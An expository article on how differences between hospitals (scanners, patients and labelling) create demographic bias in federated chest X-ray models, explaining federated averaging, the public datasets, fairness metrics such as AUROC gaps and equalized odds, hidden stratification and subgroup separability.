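# How Differences Between Hospitals Create Demographic Bias in Federated Medical-Imaging Models

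## Training one model across many hospitals

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several institutions without moving the data. In medicine, the institutions are usually hospitals and the data are often scans. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which merges the copies. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for mobile phones, and medical researchers adopted it a few years later.

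A shared model can work better for some patient groups than for others, for instance for men than for women. This is called demographic bias, and differences in hospitals' scanners, patients and image labeling can all contribute to it.

The models are neural networks, which use millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an image into a score between 0 and 1 for each disease on a list. Training requires images with known answers, called labels. The training program runs a small batch of images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the labels (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each update is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

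### Why hospitals do not simply pool their scans

The obvious way to get many images from varied patients is to copy every hospital's scans to one place. Restrictions on sharing data are one obstacle. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, lists the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), the American health privacy law (HIPAA) and the hospitals' own rules.

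Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) point out in *The future of digital health with federated learning* that even after names are deleted, a few remaining details can be enough to re-identify a patient, and that software can reconstruct a face from a CT or MRI scan of the head. Well-kept datasets are also expensive to build and commercially valuable, so their owners tend not to share them. Once a hospital has shared copies, it has no practical way to get them back.

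Before publicly releasing one hospital's X-rays in *MIMIC-CXR*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) had to remove patient details from the file headers and also from the images, because X-ray machines often burn text into the pixels. Their software found such text and blacked out anything that looked like a name or a date. Two people then checked each of 6,900 images by eye. On 2,238 written reports that the team had marked by hand, the software missed only 8 of 9,778 identifying words. Every hospital joining a pooled dataset would need to do something similar.

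Federated learning avoids the copying but does not remove all risk. Rieke and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who sees a hospital's model updates can sometimes reconstruct the data behind them. Federated learning is also still mostly a research technique, and only a few of the studies that Mir and colleagues reviewed reported real clinical use.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same 2016 paper. The server sets the starting parameters, and training then proceeds in rounds. In a hospital network one round goes like this:

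1. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to every hospital.
2. Each hospital $k$ trains its copy on its own scans, often for one epoch, and arrives at its own parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. Each hospital sends its parameters back. The scans stay put.
4. The server averages the copies, number by number, and counts each hospital in proportion to its scans.

The fourth step is the formula

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

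where $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ the number of scans at hospital $k$, and $n$ the total. Take a network of two hospitals, one with 3,000 scans and one with 1,000. If a given parameter ends local training at 0.20 in the first hospital and 0.60 in the second, the new shared value is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30. The next round starts from there.

Averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not obviously give a working network, but in one case it provably does. Suppose each hospital takes a single step using all its scans, so that $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is the hospital's gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. The average of the $g_k$, weighted by each hospital's number of scans, is exactly the gradient over all the scans together. Averaging the hospitals' parameters with the same weights therefore gives the server the same parameters as if it had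 held every scan itself.

Training that way would require an exchange with the server for every step, so in practice hospitals take many steps between exchanges. *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning* (Pandl, Leiser and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network of six hospitals, each with 28,000 training scans in batches of 32. One epoch is therefore 875 steps, during which each hospital's copy of the model trains independently of the others.

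Averaging locally trained models can miss the minimum of the shared loss. In a simple example, two hospitals of equal size train a model with one parameter, $w$. Hospital A's loss is $w^2$, which is lowest at 0. Hospital B's is $4(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1 and four times as steep. Their combined loss is lowest at 0.8. But if each hospital trains until it reaches its own minimum, the server averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5 in every round. The gap comes entirely from the local training. With real networks, hospitals do not train to their own minimum in each round, so the effect is milder, but more local training still weakens the guarantee that the procedure lowers the shared loss.

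Averaging separately trained networks works much better when they start from the same parameters. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed poorly. When they started from the same ones, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. The task was easy, but this result is why each round of FedAvg begins from a shared model, and Pandl and colleagues still used FedAvg in 2025.

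### A handful of hospitals, or millions of phones

Much of the general literature on federated learning concerns phones, and not all of it applies to hospitals. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) put a typical network of organisations at 2 to 100 members and a typical network of devices at up to ten billion. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same range for organisations.

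Hospitals in federated training are few, reliable and known by name, and they usually take part in every round. A single hospital with unusual patients therefore affects the shared model from the first round to the last, and researchers can investigate afterwards what it contributed. When the training runs on phones instead, the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, allows for some to drop out, and probably never picks the same phone twice in one training run.

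### The three chest X-ray collections

In most experiments, researchers simulate a network of hospitals by treating each public dataset, or each slice of one, as a hospital. They often use three collections of chest X-rays. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Stanford collection, and Johnson and colleagues released the Boston one. The shares of female patients below come from *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

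| Collection | Source and years | Images | Patients | Images from female patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray8 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 43.5% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | 40.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | 47.8% |

The NIH collection had 108,948 images at its first release, but later studies use the larger version in the table. Women are a minority in all three collections. Experiments that combine the collections concentrate on age and sex, partly because all three record both, while the NIH collection has no data on race. The collections share eight labels, seven for diseases and one for "no finding".

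If each collection were one hospital, weighting by size would give MIMIC-CXR 53% of the average, CheXpert 31% and the NIH 16%. A patient group common only at the NIH would then have little influence on the shared model. To remove the effect of size differences, Pandl and colleagues gave all their simulated hospitals the same number of scans.

### Heterogeneous data

Data are heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when their distribution differs between hospitals. If scans were assigned to hospitals at random, each hospital's loss would on average match the loss over the whole dataset. McMahan and colleagues use "non-IID" for cases where this does not hold, and the loss at one hospital can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all of them. In medical imaging, the differences come mainly from scanners, patients and labelling.

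The first difference between hospitals is equipment. About a third of the MIMIC-CXR images come from portable machines that staff bring to the bedside, and nearly all the rest come from the standard examination with a frontal and a side view. A hospital that contributes mostly bedside images therefore trains its copy of the model on a different kind of image than a hospital that contributes mostly standard ones. Its patients probably differ too, because people who get a portable X-ray are likely to be sicker, as Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*.

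Patients also differ between hospitals. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that people over 80 account for 16% of the images in CheXpert and 1% of those in the NIH collection.

Differences in labelling are less visible. Programs extracted the labels for these hundreds of thousands of images from radiologists' written reports, and the NIH and Stanford teams wrote different programs. Irvin and colleagues ran both on the same 1,000 Stanford reports. In their example, a program with a simple rule that "exclude" means "absent" labels "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) as negative. The Stanford program checks for "cannot exclude" first and labels the case as uncertain. On detecting uncertain mentions of pneumothorax, the NIH program scored 0.167 and the Stanford program 0.762, where 1 is perfect. The Stanford team ran this test on Stanford reports, so it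 may overstate the difference.

This disagreement often disappears later because many experiments, including that of Pandl and colleagues, count every uncertain label as "absent". Other disagreements remain. The NIH program was also much worse at recognising mentions of an enlarged heart (0.647 against 0.973), and any enlarged heart it misses is recorded as normal in the training data.

The source of a given difference between hospitals can be hard to identify. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) lists "no finding" for 39.7% of MIMIC-CXR images and 10.0% of CheXpert images. The labelling program probably didn't cause this gap, because the same program produced both sets of labels, according to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*. The remaining explanations are that patients at Stanford, where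 CheXpert was collected, were sicker, that radiologists at the two hospitals write their reports differently, or both.

### Two comparators and one score

Researchers judge a federated model by comparing it with models trained in two other ways. Pooled training, also called centralised training, trains one model on all the hospitals' data, gathered in one place. In standalone training, each hospital trains its own model on only its own data. The comparison with pooled training shows how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart, and the comparison with standalone training shows what a hospital gains by joining. If a gap between patient groups is just as large after pooled training, federated learning did not create it. Real hospitals usually cannot run the pooled comparison, for the reasons above, but researchers can simulate it with public data.

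In 2020, Rieke and colleagues cited federated models that performed nearly as well as models trained on pooled data and better than models trained at a single hospital. In 2025, Pandl and colleagues were more cautious, writing that heterogeneous data generally lower a federated model's performance, though it may still do better than a single hospital's model. Both statements concern performance across all patients, which can be good even when performance for a smaller group is poor.

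The usual measure of performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Suppose two ill patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

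AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.83, but a doctor who acts on any score above 0.5 would then miss both ill patients. AUROC still works well for rare diseases, which is one reason Pandl and colleagues give for using it. To measure the gap between women and men, they calculate AUROC separately for each group and subtract one from the other, which is one of several ways to measure such a gap.

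### More varied data, or more uneven data

Federated learning gives a model access to more kinds of patients than any one hospital sees, so Rieke and colleagues expected it to reduce some forms of bias. Early evidence comes from pooled training. In 2020, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on each of the three X-ray collections and on all three together, then measured how much the share of ill patients correctly flagged differed between groups. The average gap between the sexes was 0.045 for the combined data, compared with 0.062 to 0.190 for the single collections, and the gaps between age groups also shrank. The comparison is inexact because the combined model covered only the eight shared labels. The gaps also did not close. A federated model that Pandl and colleagues trained on the same three collections in 2025 still worked better for younger patients than for older ones.

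Differences between hospitals make a network's data more varied, but federated averaging works best when hospitals are alike. A shared model may suit most hospitals and fail the one whose patients are unlike the rest. Suppose one hospital treats far more old people than the others. If the benefit of variety is greater, its scans supply examples that the other hospitals lack, and the model gets better for old patients everywhere. If the harm from unevenness is greater, that hospital's copy of the model moves away from the others in every round, averaging undoes much of what it gained, and the shared model may end up worse for old patients than one trained on the same scans in a single place.

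## What counts as demographic bias in a shared model

A shared model can be biased by one measure and fair by another. Some measures compare how well the model ranks the patients in each group, and others compare how often it makes mistakes. Whether it counts as biased also depends on which hospitals' patients the researchers test it on.

### Gaps in ranking

Pandl and colleagues calculate a signed AUROC gap by subtracting men's AUROC from women's and old patients' from young patients', so a gap of +0.02 between the sexes means that the model ranks women's scans better than men's.

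With more than two groups, there is no natural order for the subtraction. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) formed eight groups by combining sex and race, such as Black women and Hispanic men, and subtracted the lowest AUROC from the highest. This gap can never be negative, so random error tends to inflate it. Even if a model works equally well for all eight groups, their measured AUROCs will differ a little, and the gap will be above zero.

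In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on Boston patients from MIMIC-CXR and found a median AUROC gap of 0.060 between the best- and worst-scoring race groups. Chance alone would have produced a gap of 0.046.

### Equal rankings, unequal errors

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a hospital that acts on a model's scores has to pick one. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that healthy women average 0 and ill women 1.19. Men's scores are all 0.5 higher, so healthy men average 0.5 and ill men 1.69.

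For two random women, one ill and one healthy, the difference between their scores averages 1.19 and has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the ill woman scores higher is therefore

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.19}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.84) = 0.80$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For two men the extra 0.5 cancels out, so their AUROC is also 0.80 and the AUROC gap is zero. Now the hospital flags everyone who scores above 1.0.

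| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients flagged) | 57.5% | 75.5% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients not flagged) | 84.1% | 69.1% |

The model misses about 42 of every 100 ill women and 25 of every 100 ill men. Healthy men get about twice as many false alarms as healthy women (31 per 100, against 16). If a missed illness does more harm than a false alarm, women get worse care from this model, and the AUROC gap does not show this. In theory, setting the threshold at 1.5 for men would give both sexes the same sensitivity and specificity without retraining.

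Real models show the same pattern. In 2022, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* reported that a model predicting "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR had similar AUROCs for Black and White patients but different error rates at a fixed threshold. A false positive for this label means that the model classified an ill person as healthy, so researchers often call the false positive rate the underdiagnosis rate.

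Lotfinia and colleagues have since shown that the pattern is common. Each of their models had one threshold, set to catch 80% of the ill patients in a separate validation set. Of the 117 models they tested on MIMIC-CXR, none had a statistically significant AUROC gap between the sexes, but 93 had a significant gap in false alarms. In 102 of the 117, the sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed illnesses, as in the example above. If the two rates were unrelated, this would happen in about 59. However, none of the 54 models they tested on the NIH collection had a significant gap in false alarms between the sexes.

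For age, however, the AUROC gap between groups was significant in 64 of the 117 models even among patients of the same hospital. Using different thresholds for different age groups can partly even out these models' errors, but it cannot improve how well they rank old patients.

### Measures based on errors

The usual measure for unequal errors is the equalized odds difference. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the idea behind it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016): a model satisfies equalized odds if every group has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate (one minus the specificity). The difference is the larger of the two gaps:

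$$\Delta_{EO} = \max\left(\max_a \text{TPR}_a - \min_a \text{TPR}_a,\ \ \max_a \text{FPR}_a - \min_a \text{FPR}_a\right)$$

Here $a$ runs over the groups, TPR (true positive rate) is another name for sensitivity, and FPR is the false positive rate. In the example, the sensitivity gap is 0.18 and the false positive gap is 0.15, so the equalized odds difference is 0.18. Some papers report only the sensitivity gap and call it the equal opportunity difference.

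The demographic parity difference, also called the statistical parity difference, ignores who is ill. It compares how often the model flags people in each group:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \max_a P(\text{flagged} \mid a) - \min_a P(\text{flagged} \mid a)$$

Demographic parity makes sense for loans, where approval is a benefit that people may want spread evenly, but it works poorly for diagnosis. Suppose 30% of old patients and 10% of young patients have a disease. A perfect model flags exactly those people, so its demographic parity difference is 0.20 and its equalized odds difference is zero. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) motivates equalized odds on the grounds that demographic parity rules out a perfect model when rates differ between groups. According to the review by Mir and colleagues, studies of federated learning in health care still often use demographic parity.

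The names of bias metrics are also unreliable. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) uses "statistical parity difference" for the gap between groups in the share of correct predictions, which is not what the term usually means. A reader comparing two papers has to check the formulas.

### Measures that combine fairness and performance

Equity-scaled AUC lowers a model's overall AUROC according to how far the groups differ from it. *FairEnc* (2026), which presents a model for detecting the eye disease glaucoma, gives this formula:

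$$\text{ES-AUC} = \frac{\text{AUC}}{1 + \sum_a |\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_a|}$$

AUC here means AUROC. Other papers use the same name for different formulas. *Fair Distillation* (2024) divides the sum by the number of groups, and *FairMedFM* (2024) replaces the sum with the standard deviation across groups. For a model with an overall AUROC of 0.80 and three groups at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, the *FairEnc* version gives 0.73 and the other two give 0.77. The *FairEnc* version also tends to fall as researchers split patients into more groups.

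In *FairFedMed*, a benchmark for fairness in federated medical imaging, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) prefer equity-scaled AUC when there are more than two groups, because the equal opportunity and statistical parity differences were designed to compare two. Their numbers fit the version that divides the overall AUC by one plus the sum of each group's absolute deviation from it. At one simulated hospital, a model had an overall AUC of 0.726, with 0.763 for Asian, 0.701 for Black and 0.731 for White patients. The deviations add up to 0.067, and 0.726 divided by 1.067 is 0.680, the equity-scaled AUC they report.

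Worst-group performance is the AUROC, or another score, of the group for which the model does worst. Under max-min fairness, as the benchmark *MEDFAIR* (2022) describes it, a model is fairer if its worst group does better. If one model has an AUROC of 0.80 for both sexes and another has 0.82 for women and 0.88 for men, the AUROC gap favours the first, although the second is better for both sexes. *MEDFAIR* suggests that max-min fairness may suit diagnosis better than equal performance because it fits the medical duties to do good and avoid harm.

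Measures of the performance gap between groups have a known flaw called levelling down, in which the gap shrinks because the model gets worse for some or all groups. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, show that replacing some of a model's answers with coin tosses will shrink any gap. If a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, replacing half its answers with coin tosses makes it right for 70% and 65%. This halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that real methods for enforcing equality often do a milder version of this, lowering performance for the better-served group without directly helping the other. Ferrante and Echeveste recommend reporting every group's performance next to the gap.

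Applied to the example with shifted scores, the measures disagree. The table assumes equal numbers of women and men, with 20% of each ill.

| Measure | Value | Value with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.18 | 0 |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.16 | 0 |
| Equity-scaled AUC (sum version) | 0.78 | Equal to overall AUROC (0.79) |
| Worst-group AUROC | 0.80 | Equal to the other group's (0.80) |

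The overall AUROC is slightly below the AUROC for either sex alone, because in the mixed group many healthy men score higher than ill women. The problem has little or no effect on any of the three measures built on AUROC.

### Fair to patients or fair to hospitals

In the literature on federated learning, "fairness" often refers to how the participants in the training are treated, rather than patient groups. The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood et al., 2026) lists seven notions of fairness, two of which concern groups such as women or old people. The other five concern the participants, for example whether the model works equally well for each of them or whether each gets a reward in line with its contribution.

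A model can perform equally well across hospitals but worse for one demographic group. Suppose two hospitals each have 50 ill men and 50 ill women, and at both the model correctly identifies 40 of the men and 30 of the women. Its sensitivity is 70% at each hospital, but 80% for men and 60% for women. If it instead identified 90% of both sexes at one hospital and 50% at the other, it would treat the sexes equally and the hospitals very unequally.

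Of the 38 studies that Mir and colleagues reviewed, 19 dealt with fairness between hospitals and 22 with fairness between patient groups. A claim that a method makes federated learning fairer may therefore refer to either kind of fairness.

### The whole network's patients or one hospital's

Even for a single measure and pair of groups, researchers can compute either a network-wide gap from all hospitals' patients together or a local gap from one hospital's patients. The two can differ a lot when the hospitals have different shares of each group.

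Suppose the model finds 60% of ill patients at hospital A, which takes poor images, and 90% at hospital B. At each hospital, the rate is the same for women and men. Hospital A has 80 ill women and 20 ill men, and hospital B has the reverse. Across the network, the model finds 66 of the 100 ill women (48 at A and 18 at B) and 84 of the 100 ill men, an 18-point gap that arises entirely because most of the women are at hospital A and most of the men are at hospital B.

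The reverse can happen too. Hamman and Dutta (2023) give a loan example in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*. A model approves only men at one bank and only women at another, and each bank has equal numbers of men and women. Both groups get loans at the same rate overall, even though the model discriminates completely within each bank.

Hamman and Dutta measure disparity by how much the model's decision reveals about a person's group. In symbols, the network-wide disparity is the mutual information $I(Z;\hat{Y})$ between the group $Z$ and the decision $\hat{Y}$. The local disparity, $I(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S)$, is the same quantity given that one already knows the institution $S$. Zero is perfectly fair, and with two groups of equal size the maximum is 1 bit. They split each disparity into two parts:

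$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

The unique part appears in both local and global disparity. The redundant part arises when decisions vary by institution and institutions differ in their mix of groups, as with hospitals A and B. It cannot exceed the information that a person's institution alone gives about their group, so it is zero when every hospital has the same share of women. The masked part is made up of local disparities that cancel out across the network, as with the two banks. It can remain even if all hospitals have the same mix of groups.

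Lotfinia and colleagues found this problem in real data. When they tested patients from all hospitals together, the AUROC gap between race groups was significant in 40 of 117 models. When they tested MIMIC-CXR (Boston) and CheXpert (Stanford) separately, it was significant in none. The groups were spread very unevenly across hospitals, with all 552 Hispanic test patients coming from Boston and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients from Stanford. They conclude that a fairness evaluation should usually report each hospital separately. However, the drop from 40 to zero overstates the difference, because a smaller test set makes any gap harder to confirm. The median gap in Boston alone was 0.060, almost the same as the 0.059 for all patients.

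The local gap is the relevant one for a doctor at a single hospital. Chang and Shokri (2023) study it for this reason in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, and found that federated training can widen it. But it is harder to measure, because a hospital may have few patients in the smaller group and several images of each. To check how much this can mislead, Lotfinia and colleagues randomly shuffled race labels among patients, so that only chance differences remained. A test that treated every image as independent still reported a significant gap in false alarms 52% of the time, while a test that kept each patient's images together did so 5% of the time, the expected rate. Pandl and colleagues report a network-wide gap, measured on test scans from all three collections, so differences between the collections can affect it.

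### A group that is harder to diagnose

Some groups may be harder to diagnose for any model, and even for human radiologists. Ferrante and Echeveste list this among the field's open problems.

One reasonable view is that the resulting gap is not in itself bias. Suppose some disease shows up less clearly in old people's X-rays, so that even the best possible reader would reach an AUROC of 0.80 for them and 0.88 for young people. A model that reaches both limits has a gap of 0.08, which can be closed only by making the model worse for young people. On this view, bias should mean how far the model falls short of what is achievable for each group.

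The argument for counting a gap as bias even when one group is harder to diagnose is that the patient is harmed either way. An old person whose pneumonia the model misses gets treatment late, whatever the reason, and doctors need to know which patients' scores they can trust. Nobody knows the AUROC of the best possible reader, so "harder to diagnose" can excuse almost any gap. Some of the difficulty also comes from choices that a hospital can change. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on images taken from back to front and 0.85 on images taken from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart. If one group gets the front-to-back view more often, its diagnosis is harder because of how the images were taken, not because of its anatomy.

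Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested the popular explanation that breast tissue hides parts of the lungs and so makes women's X-rays harder to read. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), they cropped the breasts out of the images. The gaps between the sexes remained, and they concluded that peculiarities of the NIH and Stanford datasets were the main cause. Results from newer models point the same way. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUROC gaps between the sexes in only one of five collections, the Spanish PadChest, where nearly all the gaps concerned enlarged hearts and favoured women. The federated models of Pandl and colleagues also ranked women's scans slightly more accurately than men's.

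Old age is a more plausible case, since most studies find gaps between age groups, and older people's chests often show several abnormalities at once. In Bissoto and colleagues' test, the AUROC was 0.83 for patients over 60 and 0.88 for the rest, but these figures don't show how much of the gap is avoidable.

Differences in how hard cases are to diagnose can also hide a bias. Ferrante and Echeveste note that people with poor access to health care tend to see a doctor later, when their disease is more advanced and easier to spot. A model may then score as well for them as for everyone else but be worse at detecting their disease early.

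It seems best to use "bias" for the gap itself, as Pandl and colleagues do, and to treat its cause as a separate question. In federated learning, comparing the model with one trained on pooled data also avoids much of the dispute, because anatomy affects both models alike. If the pooled model has an AUROC gap of 0.05 and the federated model has a gap of 0.07, difficulty alone does not explain the extra 0.02. Difficulty may still contribute, because a group that is harder to diagnose could need more training data and lose more performance when training is less efficient.

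### Badly served groups inside a good average

A model can perform well on average for a group while failing some of its members. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not record.

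*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives an example involving pneumothorax, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain that is visible on the X-ray. Models gave lower pneumothorax scores to patients without a drain, so they did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain. These include untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

Such failures persist in newer models. Bissoto and colleagues' heart model found 48% of enlarged hearts in men and 46% in women, so comparing the sexes shows almost no difference. They then used a clustering program to sort the 22,281 test images into 15 groups of similar images. In a group made up mainly of men with a high body mass index, the model found only 10% of enlarged hearts. Its accuracy in that group was still 89%, because few members had an enlarged heart and the model was usually right to predict none. If this group held a tenth of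 the men with enlarged hearts, the model would find 52% of cases among the rest and still average 48% for all men.

The 10% figure has a wide margin of error, from about 0 to 20%. The clustering also used the heart model's own predictions, so it could group low-scoring images together, and low sensitivity in such a group is partly a result of the clustering. One of the 15 groups consisted mostly of images the model had flagged, and it had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Clustering on the predictions probably explains some of the contrast with groups based on age or sex, but the drain example shows that the underlying problem is real.

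The simplest protection is to combine recorded attributes, for example by testing old women separately from young women. Only four of the 38 studies in Mir and colleagues' review considered overlapping groups like these. Combining attributes still misses anything the records leave out, such as subtle differences in how a machine took the image, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. Clustering may miss these too, because the clusters come from what the network has learned, and training teaches it to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis. Missing records also limit the remedies, because most methods for improving the worst group's performance need to know who belongs to which group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that hospitals often lack these records.

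## How scanner and labelling differences turn into gaps between patient groups

A poor scanner or an error-prone labelling program at one hospital can make a shared model worse for that hospital's patients, or for everyone in the network. This creates a gap between groups, such as women and men or young and old patients, only if the fault affects one group more than others, or if the model infers the group from the image and learns a different rule for it.

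The gap between patient groups depends on how much the model's performance differs between hospitals and how unevenly the groups are spread across them. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the model found 60% of ill patients at one and 90% at the other, a difference of 30 points. The hospital where it did worse had shares of the network's ill women and ill men that differed by 60 points, so the gap between the sexes was 30 × 0.6 = 18 points. If that hospital had treated the same share of each sex, the gap would have been zero, but the model would still have found only 60% of its ill patients.

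Gaps between patient groups can also arise within one hospital, for instance if older patients get front-to-back X-rays more often than younger ones. According to *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026), this view often has lower resolution and may affect which diagnoses appear in the labels.

### Recognising the group from the image

Subgroup separability is how easily a model can tell from an image which group a patient belongs to. Researchers measure it by training a model to predict the group and reporting the model's AUROC.

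*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) did this for eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute.

| Images | Groups | AUROC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin | Under 60, or 60 and over | 0.80 |
| Retina | Under 60, or 60 and over | 0.81 |
| Skin | Lighter or darker skin | 0.89 |
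| Chest X-ray (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR) | Under 60, or 60 and over | 0.92, 0.93 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR) | White or non-White | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR) | Sex | 0.98, 0.99 |

These models date from 2023, and the values for the retina may be low partly because that dataset had only 420 images. Chest X-rays, which most federated experiments use, reveal all three attributes.

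Models can predictably tell women's chests from men's, but their ability to recognise race was a surprise, because radiologists generally thought race impossible to see in a scan. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported AUROCs for race of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. Patient characteristics that might have explained this predicted race much less accurately. Body-mass index alone had an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Models trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location could still recognise race, so the signal does not come only from differences in scanners and patients between hospitals.

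Some of the signal for race comes from how staff take the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that correcting for such factors also reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between race groups. Lotfinia and colleagues describe the correction as choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. In 2025, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reported that models could identify race from heart MRI with high accuracy, mostly from fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the images.

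A model that could recognise a patient group doesn't necessarily do so when it diagnoses disease. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024), a model trained to predict race from mammograms reached an AUROC of 0.95, while models first trained to judge breast density and then adapted to predict race reached only 0.79 to 0.83.

Researchers at MIT and Emory University trained over 3,000 models and found that the more strongly a model encoded an attribute, the larger its fairness gap for that attribute, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Evaluates Issues to Consider When Implementing Medical Imaging AI* (2024). This is a correlation, and it may arise because older patients' chests look different, which could make their age easy to recognise and their diseases hard to diagnose. When the training labels were clean, Jones and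 colleagues found no significant link between how separable the groups were and how strongly their models encoded them. The link appeared when they corrupted one group's labels, which suggests that a model encodes a patient's group mainly when doing so helps predict the labels.

### How one hospital's scanner enters the shared model

According to the review *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), CT scanners differ in scanning angles and X-ray intensity, and MRI scanners differ in magnetic field strength and reconstruction software.

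These differences can matter even when the patients are alike. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) tested three AI systems on mammograms from Philips and GE machines. When the researchers chose a threshold on Philips images and used it on GE images, one system detected 30% fewer cancers. The reverse raised its false positive rate by 442%. The women at the different sites had similar ages, breast density and cancer rates, so the researchers ruled out patient differences as the main cause.

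A model's performance can also vary a lot between scanners but only a little between demographic groups. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared a brain MRI model's AUROCs by age, sex, race and scanner manufacturer. The main differences were between manufacturers, on two types of scan, which the researchers attributed to most of the pretraining images coming from Siemens machines.

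Models can also learn to tell hospitals apart. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which of four collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH's or the Spanish PadChest) an X-ray came from. Its sensitivity was 0.985, against 0.25 for guessing, even though all the images showed the same view. Likely clues include text printed on the image and each hospital's contrast processing. Scanner effects can persist even after harmonisation (statistical adjustment to make sites comparable), as they did in a brain MRI study cited in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026).

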